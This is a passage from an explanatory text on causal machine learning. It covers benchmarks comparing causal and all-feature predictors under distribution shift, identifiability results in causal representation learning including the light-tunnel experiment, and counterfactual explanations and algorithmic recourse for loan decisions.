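The causal group is deliberately strict. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but it counts as only arguably causal because insulin therapy can also make patients gain weight. Some tasks therefore have few causal features. The diabetes data have 25 features, of which 4 are causal and 17 arguably causal. In the two tasks based on intensive care records, 5 of the 7,491 features are causal and 1,445 are arguably causal.

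Nastl and Hardt trained models on each group of features, and on all the features together, using data from some environments and holding out others. They used standard methods, such as ensembles of decision trees and neural networks, along with methods designed for robustness. They tuned each method over 50 trials and picked the version with the highest accuracy on validation data, which came only from the training environments. They then measured accuracy on unseen cases from both the training and the held-out environments. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results.

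### All the features beat the causes

On all sixteen tasks, the models that used every feature had the highest accuracy, up to the margin of error, in both the old and new environments. The arguably causal features also did at least as well as the strictly causal ones on every task.

The causal models were less accurate, and they were generally no better at keeping their accuracy in a new environment. In seven tasks, the models with all the features had a significantly smaller drop. The causal models had a smaller drop only in predicting hospital deaths, where they predicted the most common outcome for every patient. A model that ignores its inputs in this way is very stable but of no use to a doctor. In seven of the sixteen tasks, the causal features held so little information that the causal models essentially predicted the most common outcome every time.

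Some of the margins are small. On the diabetes task, the feature groups and a constant guess all have accuracies within about one percentage point of each other in the new environment. On the income task, the feature groups' accuracies span more than ten points. Plain accuracy can hide differences when one outcome is rare, but Nastl and Hardt found the same pattern with balanced accuracy, which gives each outcome equal weight.

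The results for anti-causal features fit the causal view least well. In the five tasks that had such features, using them alone predicted no better than a constant guess in the old environments, and in two of those tasks it did extremely badly in the new ones. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environments in all five. An effect of the outcome can contain information that the measured causes lack, as $X_2$ did in the earlier worked example.

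Nastl and Hardt tested invariant risk minimisation and four related methods, which look for invariance themselves, on the eight tasks that had enough training environments. None improved on a standard model trained on the arguably causal features in any task, and their accuracy mostly fell between that of standard models trained on the strict group and on the broader one. These methods may have found much the same causal features as the experts, or they may have had little predictive power.

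Algorithms for discovering causes did no better. Invariant causal prediction returned a cause in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it. The PC algorithm, which infers causal links from patterns of statistical independence, returned causes in four of fourteen tasks. For unemployment, it returned a person's occupation and the number of weeks they had worked in the past year as causes, though working fewer weeks is a result of unemployment.

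Nastl and Hardt do not think these results refute the theory, because such data are unlikely to meet its assumptions. They also point out that social scientists never expected causal effects to be universal. For instance, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California.

Nastl and Hardt also offer a reason why using all available features can work. Suppose the new environment contains the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people with identical features have the same chance of the outcome in both places. The best prediction for each kind of person is then the same in both, so a model that has learned it will still make the best predictions after the shift. Having more features also lets the model distinguish more finely between people. Nastl and Hardt conclude that it is now up to proponents of causal methods to produce real benchmarks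 on which those methods perform better.

### Were the features really causes?

A defender of the theory can reply that the experiment never tested the true set of causes. The guarantee applies only when the predictor uses every direct cause of the outcome and none of its effects. The strict group leaves out probable causes such as obesity, while the broader group includes features that diabetes also influences. Neither includes a measure of inherited risk. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that hidden confounders may also distort the relation between the causal features and the outcome.

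The researchers trained another 468,000 models to check how much their choice of causal features mattered. With one exception, removing a single feature from the causal group never produced a model that beat the one using all the features. They also tested 500 random groups of features for each task, which required no judgement about causes, and almost none did significantly better than the full set. This second test is stronger evidence for tasks with few features. The seven features in the task on lead exposure in children allow only 128 groups, so 500 draws could cover nearly all of them, but the 25 features in the diabetes task allow more than 33 million, so 500 draws cover very few.

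The exception was the task of predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. Every group of features that beat the full set lacked the feature that records which skill the question tests, such as rounding. That feature is almost certainly a cause of the answer, so this exception does not support causal selection.

The reply is right that these results do not disprove the theorem. It is a weaker defence of the practical advice, because anyone building a model for a hospital must work from the same kind of incomplete data and the same medical literature as Nastl and Hardt did.

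### DomainBed and the image benchmarks

Image researchers had already had a similar disappointment. By 2020 they had proposed many methods for making models work in new environments, but each group tested its own method with its own data, networks and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test, DomainBed, with seven image datasets, nine methods and three rules for choosing between versions of a model. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat the best of the special methods across all the datasets.

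The rules for choosing a model mattered because a researcher who tunes a method on the test environment already knows something about the supposedly unknown shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method without such a rule is incomplete. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation. Gardner and colleagues found a similar pattern in tabular data with TableShift. Their finding does not independently support Nastl and Hardt's result, because most of Nastl and Hardt's tasks come from TableShift.

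DomainBed's datasets contain only three to six environments each, which is few for methods that learn by comparing environments. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that DomainBed's protocol does not properly account for networks already trained on other images, which may have included pictures much like those in the "unseen" environment.

Later work has complicated the earlier findings without reversing them. On WILDS, a collection of ten datasets from real applications such as satellite imagery and tissue analysis, even methods that do well on synthetic tests still show large losses of accuracy. Kaur, Kiciman and Sharma, in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, note that methods that succeed on one kind of shift fail on another, and that accuracy falls further when several attributes shift at once.

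Like Wang and Veitch, they conclude that the choice of method should depend on how the data arose. In related work, *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2024) divides the causal graphs that researchers have studied into those where ordinary training already finds stable features and those where it does not. If most benchmarks belong to the first type, that would explain why ordinary training succeeds on them.

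### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks do have this problem. It starts from a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which models with higher accuracy in the training environments also tend to have higher accuracy in new ones. Many researchers took this as a sign that spurious correlations do little harm in practice.

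A medical example shows what should happen if a benchmark does contain a harmful shift. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will do very well on such data but miss patients who haven't been treated yet. Among untreated patients, the models that relied most on the tube would do worst, so higher accuracy in training would go with lower accuracy in use.

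Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a distribution shift to expose a model's reliance on spurious features. They show that when these conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears, meaning that models with higher accuracy before the shift no longer tend to have higher accuracy after it. Most of the leading datasets they audited still show accuracy on the line. On those datasets, using spurious features does not lower a model's accuracy after the shift, so a causal method cannot raise it by removing them. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for data from natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the world sharply enough to break a correlation.

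Not every benchmark is designed to break the relation between input and label. *NICO++* (2023) presents it as a strength that its images vary greatly between environments while the relation between image and label hardly changes. These conditions suit ordinary training, provided the training examples are varied enough.

A benchmark that shows accuracy on the line overall can still hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks for groups of examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse out of distribution. Some of the groups they found made up more than half of the test set. An algorithm that searches for a reversal has a good chance of finding one, so the size of the groups alone is weak evidence. The result is more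 persuasive because the examples within a group have similar content, which suggests a shared cause of failure.

The audit Stanford HAI describes covered datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, but the criticism plausibly applies to Nastl and Hardt's tasks too, where the models with the highest accuracy in the old environments also had the highest in the new ones. But the shifts in those tasks can't all have been mild, because models trained only on anti-causal features did extremely badly in two of the five new environments. Even in those two, combining the anti-causal features with the causal ones helped.

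The criticism also weakens the proponents' own case. If ordinary differences between states, years and hospitals rarely include harmful shifts, someone who expects only those differences has little reason to give up useful features. The case for causal features is stronger when there is a specific reason to expect a correlation to fail, as with the chest tube, which is present only after a doctor has made the diagnosis the model is meant to make.

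Tests with a built-in harmful shift show how much causal predictors could gain. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports one such test, a simulated version of the coloured digits. When colour matches the label in 98% of the training cases, an ordinarily trained predictor falls to 14% accuracy on the new data. A predictor that uses only shape stays near 85%, although the experimenters chose that feature for it.

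When a method has to find the stable feature itself, the advantage can be much smaller. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports a test on a version of the coloured digits with 500 training images. Invariant risk minimisation reached 72% accuracy on the shifted data and ordinary training reached 69%, a difference about as large as the variation between repeated runs. A model given only grey images reached 82%.

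### Studies that report gains

*CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct counter-evidence on tabular data. It presents a program that automates feature engineering, combining the columns of a table into new ones, for example by dividing one by another. The program first learns a causal graph from the data and sorts the columns into direct causes of the outcome, indirect causes and the rest. Three reinforcement learning agents then choose which columns to combine and how. The agents are rewarded mainly for predictive accuracy, with a bonus for using causes.

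They tested the program on Folktables, which draws on the same United States census survey as four of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. Each entry shows the score in the training environment, then in the new one. GRFG is a similar program without causal guidance.

| Shift | Original columns | GRFG | CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
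| Income, California to Ohio | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.81 → 0.63 | 0.80 → 0.74 |
| Employment, California to Texas | 0.81 → 0.67 | 0.75 → 0.39 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 0.69 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.37 | 0.79 → 0.72 |

CAFE beat the original columns by 0.05 to 0.12 in the new environments. In the first two rows, it was slightly less accurate in the training environment, which is the kind of trade-off the theory describes.

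These gains are large for natural shifts, but the experiment does not show that causal knowledge produced them. It covers only three shifts and reports no margins of error. The main evaluations use a standard tree-based model on its default settings, whereas Nastl and Hardt tuned every method over 50 trials, so the baseline may be weaker than it could be. The Folktables comparison also does not test CAFE with random groups in place of the causal ones. Malarkkan and colleagues ran that test on other datasets, where causal groups gave gains of 5–12% over random groups, compared with 2–6% for groups based on correlation. Part of the benefit therefore came from having informative groups of any kind.

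CAFE does not contradict Nastl and Hardt either, because it never discards the columns that are not causes, and Malarkkan and colleagues did not test a model restricted to the causes. CAFE's agents can ignore the graph whenever a different choice predicts better. Malarkkan and colleagues think this flexibility is why CAFE tolerates mistakes in the graph.

In simulated data modelled on an industrial process for making materials, CAFE was 4.3% ahead of GRFG when one true cause was hidden and 1.2% ahead when three were. CAFE kept its lead after small and moderate changes to the mechanism that produces the outcome, but lost it after large ones.

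Researchers have also claimed gains on images. Nastl and Hardt themselves call Salaudeen and Koyejo's results promising on two datasets, one of wild animals and one of urban and non-urban scenes. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, report consistent improvements from a method that checks whether replacing part of a model's representation changes its predictions. They added this check because a feature can carry little information about the label yet stay the same across environments, simply because the same equipment processed all the images.

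### Evidence from medicine

Causal prediction could be useful in intensive care, where hospitals differ and errors are serious. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that warns of six dangerous outcomes, including kidney injury and sepsis, up to 24 hours ahead. It learns a causal graph from patient records and predicts each outcome using only the 17 to 27 variables, out of 39, that the graph marks as direct causes. The researchers trained it on patients aged up to 75 and report that it did better than several existing methods for robust prediction when tested on about 52,000 older patients.

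But some of these "causes" are effects. For kidney injury, the system selected creatinine, a substance that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Cheng and colleagues themselves describe it as a diagnostic marker that reflects kidney dysfunction. The system seems to have found variables that reliably precede a diagnosis, whether they cause the disease or result from it. Its success is at least as compatible with Nastl and Hardt's finding that effects help prediction as with the case for using only causes.

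The test also used past records, and age was the main thing that changed. A convincing demonstration would compare the errors of a causal model and a well-tuned conventional one, running side by side in a working hospital or factory, through a change that neither had been trained for. Nastl and Hardt suggest starting with predicting deaths from pneumonia among patients outside hospital, and predicting hospital deaths before and after a change in the clinical information system. Earlier research suggests that causal methods could help with both.

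### More data, or more varied data

Another approach is to remove spurious correlations from the training data instead of from the model. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* shows that this can work well in a test on coloured digits. Increasing the training set from 500 to 2,000 images raised the accuracy of ordinary training on the shifted data from 69% to 90%. Switching to invariant risk minimisation added only three points with 500 images and one point with 2,000.

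More data helped there because shape predicted the label very well. The grey-image model reached 93% accuracy with 2,000 images, so ordinary training could learn to rely on shape once it had seen enough digits. In the simulation where colour matched the label 98% of the time and shape gave only about 85% accuracy, more images of the same kind would not have helped, because relying on colour was the best strategy for the training data.

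In that situation the training data need to contain exceptions. Salaudeen and Koyejo compared two ways of adding a fourth environment to the coloured digits, whose test environment reverses the usual link between colour and label. Accuracy in the worst environment was far below the median when the added environment had the usual link, at a strength of 70%, but close to the median for all the methods they tried when the link was reversed, at 80%. The same amount of extra data helped only if it broke the right correlation, and the experimenters knew which correlation to break.

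Developers of very large models hope to avoid this problem by collecting data so varied that most correlations break somewhere. Salaudeen told Stanford HAI that he disputes researchers' frequent assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees good performance in use. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) supports his view. It tested large models that process both images and text on questions where a spurious correlation points to the wrong answer, and the best model answered 37.9% correctly. This result shows that training on huge collections of images and text had not removed the weakness from the models tested, which date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. It does not measure how often current models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because the models tested are older and the questions target a known weakness.

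A little data from the new environment can help more than a lot of data from elsewhere. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes a method that uses no causal graph. It takes a small number of unlabelled examples from the environment where the system will be used and prepares the system for a range of possible shifts around them. Compared with ordinary training, it raised accuracy in that environment by 38.9 percentage points on a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, by 49.5 points on a set of celebrity faces and by 6.6 points on coloured digits. Most of the rival methods that also used such examples did little better than ordinary training, and some did worse. A hospital about to install a diagnostic system can usually supply unlabelled scans of its own patients, but no such examples exist for changes that have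 not happened yet.

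## Learning causal variables from raw data

Unlike a table, a photograph of a retina has no column for how advanced the disease is or how bright the room was. Causal representation learning assumes that a small number of hidden variables $z = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$ produce the pixels $x$ through an unknown function:

$$x = g(z)$$

The hidden variables have their own structural causal model, so some may influence others. The learner receives only $x$ and has to recover both the hidden variables and the arrows between them. This is more ambitious than invariant risk minimisation, which looks only for features that predict one label reliably. The main theoretical obstacle is identifiability, or whether the data and assumptions leave only one possible answer.

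### Why observation is not enough

Suppose that two independent variables, $z_1$ and $z_2$, produce a set of images, and that each has a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives a new pair:

$$w_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Each new variable has mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is zero, which for Gaussian variables like these means they are independent. So $w_1$ and $w_2$ are also independent standard Gaussians. A function that rotates them back and then applies $g$ produces the same images, so we couldn't tell which pair is real from any number of images.

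If $z_1$ is the brightness of the room and $z_2$ is the severity of the disease, then $w_1$ and $w_2$ each mix the two. A system that used $w_1$ and $w_2$ could reproduce the photographs perfectly, but a doctor who took $w_1$ for severity would mistake changes in the lighting for changes in the disease.

The problem extends beyond Gaussian variables and rotations. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that for any set of two or more independent variables with a probability density, infinitely many transformations leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one. A method that has only the images therefore cannot distinguish the original variables from the transformed ones. The theorem covers only independent variables, which correspond to a causal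 graph with no arrows, but Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent ones.

Locatello and colleagues did not conclude that the task is hopeless. The theorem allows any generative process, and real processes may have structure that a method could exploit if its built-in assumptions happened to suit it. To test whether existing methods' assumptions were enough, they trained more than 12,000 models. They ran six methods on seven image datasets with known factors such as shape and position, using six settings per method and 50 random starting points per setting.

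The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random starting point. The researchers could not tell a good run from a bad one without knowing the true factors. When they took the settings that scored best on one dataset and measure and applied them to a different dataset and measure, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one only 54.9% of the time. Better separation also did not reliably reduce the number of examples needed to learn a later task, although few of these models separated the factors well enough for a fair test.

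### What an intervention adds

Suppose someone takes a second set of images after raising $z_1$ by 2. Only one true variable has changed, but $w_1$ has risen by $2/\sqrt{2} = \sqrt{2}$ and $w_2$ has fallen by the same amount. If we know that the intervention affected only one variable, we can rule out the rotated pair.

This also works when $g$ is complicated. We can train a classifier to tell the second set of images from the first. With enough data, it learns the ratio between the probability densities of the two sets. Because $g$ is the same in both, its effect on the densities cancels out, and so does the density of $z_2$. What remains is

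$$\log \frac{p_{\text{after}}(x)}{p_{\text{before}}(x)} = -\frac{(z_1 - 2)^2}{2} + \frac{z_1^2}{2} = 2z_1 - 2$$

The classifier has therefore recovered $z_1$, apart from its scale and starting point, without any information about $g$ except that it is the same invertible function in both sets. Methods that learn from comparisons like this are called contrastive.

The assumption that only one variable moved is essential. If the real variables were $w_1$ and $w_2$, and an intervention had moved both by $\sqrt{2}$ in opposite directions, the images would have been the same.

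### The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis

Schölkopf and colleagues conjecture that a small change in a distribution usually affects only a few of the factors into which a causal graph divides it. This conjecture, which they call the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, is a reason to expect changes this simple.

The altitudes and average temperatures of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland illustrate the idea. Altitude influences temperature, so the causal factorization of the joint distribution is $P(\text{altitude})\,P(\text{temperature} \mid \text{altitude})$. The first factor differs between the countries because their stations are at different heights, but the second describes physics that is nearly the same in both. In the reverse factorization, $P(\text{temperature})\,P(\text{altitude} \mid \text{temperature})$, both factors differ. A learner that tries different candidate variables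 and causal directions can therefore prefer the description in which the fewest parts change between environments.

The hypothesis describes a general tendency and has exceptions. A hospital that moves to a new building may get new scanners, new staff and different patients in the same week. The hypothesis also doesn't help separate two variables that always change together, such as a scanner's model and its operator if each operator uses only one machine. Schölkopf and colleagues note that the variables a system can extract, and their level of detail, depend on which changes appear in its data. Most of the theorems about interventions require a stricter condition, that each environment differs from normal conditions in exactly one mechanism.

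### What the theorems guarantee

The strongest theorems show that a learner can recover the hidden variables "up to permutation and rescaling". Permutation means that the variables are in an arbitrary order and have no names. Rescaling means that each variable is in arbitrary units, just as temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Some theorems also allow the scale to be stretched in some places and compressed in others. But each learned variable corresponds to exactly one true variable, which rules out blends like $w_1$.

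*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) proves that data from interventions cannot remove these remaining ambiguities. Someone still has to look at examples to work out what each learned variable represents, such as brightness. The units are also arbitrary, so we can't use the variables to predict the exact size of an intervention's effect. However, the strength of each causal influence, measured by how much the joint distribution would change if we cut its arrow in the causal graph, is the same in every permitted solution.

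How much data a learner needs depends on what we assume about the hidden variables. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the hidden variables are linearly related, with Gaussian noise, while $g$ can be any smooth function that gives different images for different values of $z$. The learner needs one dataset from normal conditions and, for each variable, one from a perfect intervention, which removes all influence of the variable's usual causes. It doesn't need to know which variable each intervention targeted, or to see the same cases before and after an intervention. Under these conditions, it can recover all the variables and the causal graph, up to permutation and rescaling.

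Von Kügelgen and colleagues drop the assumption of linear relations. For two hidden variables, data from normal conditions and from one perfect intervention on each variable are still enough, unless the mechanisms before and after the interventions match in a finely tuned way. For any larger number, they prove that the variables can be recovered from two different perfect interventions on each, so ten variables would require twenty datasets. The learner must also know how many variables there are and which pairs of datasets come from interventions on the same variable.

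That last requirement is stronger than it sounds. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that, for single-variable interventions, knowing which interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing every target, apart from the variables' names. We can give each group of interventions that share a target an arbitrary number and use it as the variable's name.

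A small example shows why the interventions have to be perfect. Suppose $z_2 = z_1 + u$, where $u$ is noise independent of $z_1$. We could also describe the same images with $z_1$ and $u$, which have no arrow between them. An imperfect intervention that changes only the distribution of $u$ alters one variable in either description, so we can't use it to choose between them. A perfect intervention sets $z_2$ independently of $z_1$. In the other description, $u = z_2 - z_1$ would then depend on $z_1$, which no perfect intervention on $u$ could cause. With imperfect interventions, Buchholz and colleagues can recover only which variables are upstream of which others, and only if the interventions change more than the noise.

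Many real interventions are imperfect. For example, a drug that lowers blood pressure by ten points doesn't change how much diet and age affect it. This kind of recovery also requires at least one intervention on each hidden variable when interventions are the only source of variation in the data, as *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) shows.

Weaker assumptions can be enough if the aim is to recover only the graph. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) shows how to recover the graph for hidden variables that we observe through separate measurements. This requires at most one unknown intervention per hidden variable, and the number of hidden variables doesn't need to be known.

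Paired examples provide more information than separate datasets. If we have two photographs of the same scene, before and after a change to $z_1$, we can compare them and see that $z_2$ stayed the same. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that such pairs are counterfactual data, which are harder to obtain than ordinary experimental data.

A related approach uses several views of the same case, such as a camera image and a sensor reading, that depend on different but overlapping sets of hidden variables. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) describes a method of this kind that is theoretically guaranteed to recover the shared variables as a block. The block contains all the information about those variables and nothing else, but it may still mix them together.

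Time order can help too, because causes come before their effects. CITRIS, another method that Gamella and colleagues describe, learns from sequences. It assumes that each variable depends only on the state one step earlier, so all the arrows point forward in time. It also needs a record of which variables someone intervened on at each step.

A restriction on $g$ can sometimes replace interventions. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) proves that observational data are enough if $g$ is a polynomial and the hidden variables have independent support, meaning that the value of one never limits the range of another. For example, two such variables that each range from −1 to 1 fill a square when plotted against each other. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond, in which an extreme value of one variable forces the other to be zero, so we can reject the rotated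 pair. This result is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which allows $g$ to be far more complicated than a polynomial.

All of these results describe what is possible in principle. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) says that much of the field's work, including the paper's own theorem, concerns what a learner could recover from infinite data. In simulations with two hidden variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues fitted a separate model for each possible graph and assignment of targets, and the correct model usually fitted best. But this approach quickly becomes computationally impractical as variables are added, since five variables already allow 29,281 possible graphs.

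### The light tunnel

Researchers have mostly tested new methods on synthetic data that they generated to match their own assumptions. Real data seldom come with a record of the true hidden variables to check the results against. Gamella and colleagues avoided this problem by using a physical apparatus whose causes they controlled.

The apparatus is a closed tunnel with a coloured light at one end and a camera at the other. Two polarising filters sit between the light and the camera, and dim the light by an amount that depends on the angle between the filters. The five hidden variables are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The researchers set these variables by computer, so they could impose any causal graph on them and carry out perfect interventions. For the contrastive method, they collected 10,000 images under normal conditions and another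 10,000 for an intervention on each variable.

The researchers chose one method from each of three families: the contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues, a method that uses several views, and CITRIS. They gave each method data that met its assumptions about the hidden variables. The only thing they did not tailor to the methods was $g$, here the physics of the tunnel and the camera. They also built a noise-free simulator of the tunnel and ran the same tests on its output.

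| Method and measure | Ideal score | Simulated tunnel | Real tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive method: correlation with the true inputs | 1 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Contrastive method: errors in the causal graph | 0 | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| CITRIS: match between learned variables and their own inputs | 1 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| CITRIS: strongest match with a wrong input | 0 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The contrastive method did fairly well in the simulation but failed on the real images, where five random starting points led to very different graphs. Gamella and colleagues attribute this to noise. The light flickers, the camera adds its own errors, and the filters change the strength of both. Buchholz and colleagues say their theory also covers noise, but only if it is independent of the hidden variables and simply added to the image.

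CITRIS failed in both versions of the tunnel, so noise cannot be the main reason. The method that uses several views had one success, recovering the colours from the images and light-sensor readings. It could not recover the filter angles from the images and angle-sensor readings, even though those readings were almost exact copies of the angles.

The images contained enough information to recover all five inputs, but the methods failed to extract it without labels. When Gamella and colleagues trained an ordinary network with the correct answers, it could reliably predict all five inputs from new images. The dimming depends only on the difference between the filters' angles, but reflections from the filter frames leave a halo that reveals the position of each filter.

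Gamella and colleagues used the original code where they could, consulted the developers of two of the methods, reproduced earlier results on synthetic data and tried many settings. They still can't rule out that CITRIS or the method that uses several views would have worked with a different network or more data. They left out a measure that CITRIS's developers had used to choose between models during training, because it requires knowing the true variables.

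These failures don't contradict the theorems, because the tunnel's noise breaks the assumptions of the contrastive method and the other two failures may be due to training. But the tunnel was an easy case in most respects. It had only five hidden variables, which the researchers could change at will, and tens of thousands of images, whereas a hospital has to work with whatever changes occur. Gamella and colleagues say that only a failure is informative, since a method that passed could still fail on a more complex system. They conclude that theory is no longer the only obstacle and that the field needs reliable, reproducible software as much as weaker assumptions.

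### Scoring a method without knowing the answer

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) finds that every standard measure of identifiability fails in at least one common setting. When the true variables are correlated with one another, the correlation score in the first row of the table can reach 0.97 for a representation that has not recovered them. The tunnel's inputs were correlated by design, so the 0.89 in the simulation may overstate how well the contrastive method did. This flaw inflates scores, so it is unlikely to explain the low score on the real images.

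Better simulations avoid part of the problem. *CausalVerse* (2025) provides realistic simulated images and videos together with the causal process that generated them, so researchers no longer have to choose between crude synthetic data and real tasks with unknown causes. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) uses it because true causal factors are difficult to obtain in real datasets. But the simulated images may not contain the kind of noise that made the contrastive method fail in the light tunnel.

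Genetics looks like a more promising source of real data, because laboratories can switch off a chosen gene and measure how the activity of thousands of others changes. Buchholz and colleagues cite genomics and robotics as fields where interventional data are common and where causal representation learning has already been used effectively. But these experiments don't reveal the true hidden variables, which might be processes such as cell division or the response to stress. Researchers can check whether a method predicts the effect of switching off a new combination of genes, but a method can predict accurately even if its variables are blended, just as $w_1$ and $w_2$ reproduced the images perfectly. Switching off one gene may also disturb several processes at once, which would violate the assumption that each intervention has a single target. Gamella and colleagues argue more generally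 that real datasets without a known answer can illustrate an application but don't allow an in-depth analysis of whether the method worked.

### Weaker assumptions, and use in frontier systems

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) introduces a method that doesn't require the user to know in advance which of Wang and Veitch's three causal structures fits a problem. In the paper's example, a hospital wants to predict a disease from symptoms, biomarkers and vital signs, each of which has a different causal relation to the disease. The method measures how badly a representation violates the kind of invariance that goes with each structure. During training, it gradually shifts weight to the kind that the representation can satisfy while still predicting well.

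The last condition is necessary because a representation that ignores its input satisfies the other two perfectly. The method also needs environments that differ enough to tell the structures apart, and it chooses only among those three structures. Behnam and Wang report that it identified the correct structure in synthetic data and achieved the best accuracy to date on three of DomainBed's image datasets. The accuracy results are evidence about predicting labels in new environments, but they don't show that the method has recovered the variables behind the images. Showing that would require a test like the light tunnel.

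None of the researchers behind these methods claims that a frontier AI system uses them. Buchholz and colleagues contrast such methods with GPT-4, which performs very well although nobody knows whether its internal representations correspond to the process that generated its data. Gamella and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers in the field acknowledge its lack of real-world applications. Developers publish few details of how they train their largest models, so some may use these methods without announcing it. A large model may also have formed something like causal variables through ordinary training, but the theorems do not guarantee this, and finding out would require examining the trained network.

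## Counterfactual explanations of individual decisions

When a bank's computer system rejects a loan application, the applicant may want to know what would have changed the decision. Two kinds of answer are called counterfactuals. One is a change to the application data that would have changed the system's output. The other is an action the applicant could take, such as earning more, that would lead to approval. Finding the second kind requires a causal model of the applicant's finances.

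Suppose the bank's score is the applicant's income plus twice their savings, both in thousands of pounds, and it approves anyone who scores at least 100. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 20 scores 80, so the bank refuses the loan.

### The smallest change that flips the output

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way to explain automated decisions without revealing how the system works. In their example, a rejected applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. If $f$ is the system, $x$ the applicant's data and $y'$ the desired output, the method looks for altered data $x'$ that solve

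$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalises outputs that differ from $y'$, and $d$ is the distance between the altered data and the real data. In practice, the computer keeps increasing $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$. For $d$, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies in the data, then adding the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

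In the loan example, the applicant would reach 100 with 20 more income or 10 more savings. The change in savings is smaller in absolute terms, but if incomes vary three times as much as savings, the change in income is smaller relative to that variation. Measuring changes this way therefore gives the applicant a different explanation.

The choice of distance had a large effect when Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades. They looked for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. With an ordinary squared distance, one student's grade-point average had to rise from 2.7 to 8.4, far above the usual maximum. With the distance they recommend, the same student's grade-point average stayed at 2.7 and their entrance exam score rose from 18.3 to 34.9. For a black student with an exam score of 28, the method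 changed the score to 33.5 and the student's race to white. This shows that the network's predictions depend on race, but an explanation that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that race was irrelevant.

The method treats features as independent of one another. Wachter and colleagues justify this on the grounds that accurate causal models are difficult to build and to explain to the public, and that people can use the explanations to check their data for mistakes. If the bank recorded our applicant's income as 40 when it was really 60, correcting the mistake would leave the savings at 20 and bring the score to exactly 100, which we can calculate without a causal model.

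### What the applicant could do

Wachter and colleagues also wanted their explanations to help people get a better decision next time. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that this requires causal reasoning, because changing one feature often changes others. They treat each possible action as an intervention in a structural causal model and look for the one that leads to approval with the least effort.

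Suppose that income influences savings in the loan example:

$$\text{savings} = 0.3 \times \text{income} + U$$

where $U$ stands for everything else that affects how much someone has saved. We can work out the effect of a raise in three steps:

1. Infer the noise. The applicant has savings of 20 and an income of 40, so $U = 20 - 12 = 8$.
2. Apply the change. Set income to $40 + \Delta$ and leave the equation for savings as it is.
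3. Recompute the other variables. Savings become $0.3 \times (40 + \Delta) + 8 = 20 + 0.3\Delta$, so the score becomes $80 + 1.6\Delta$.

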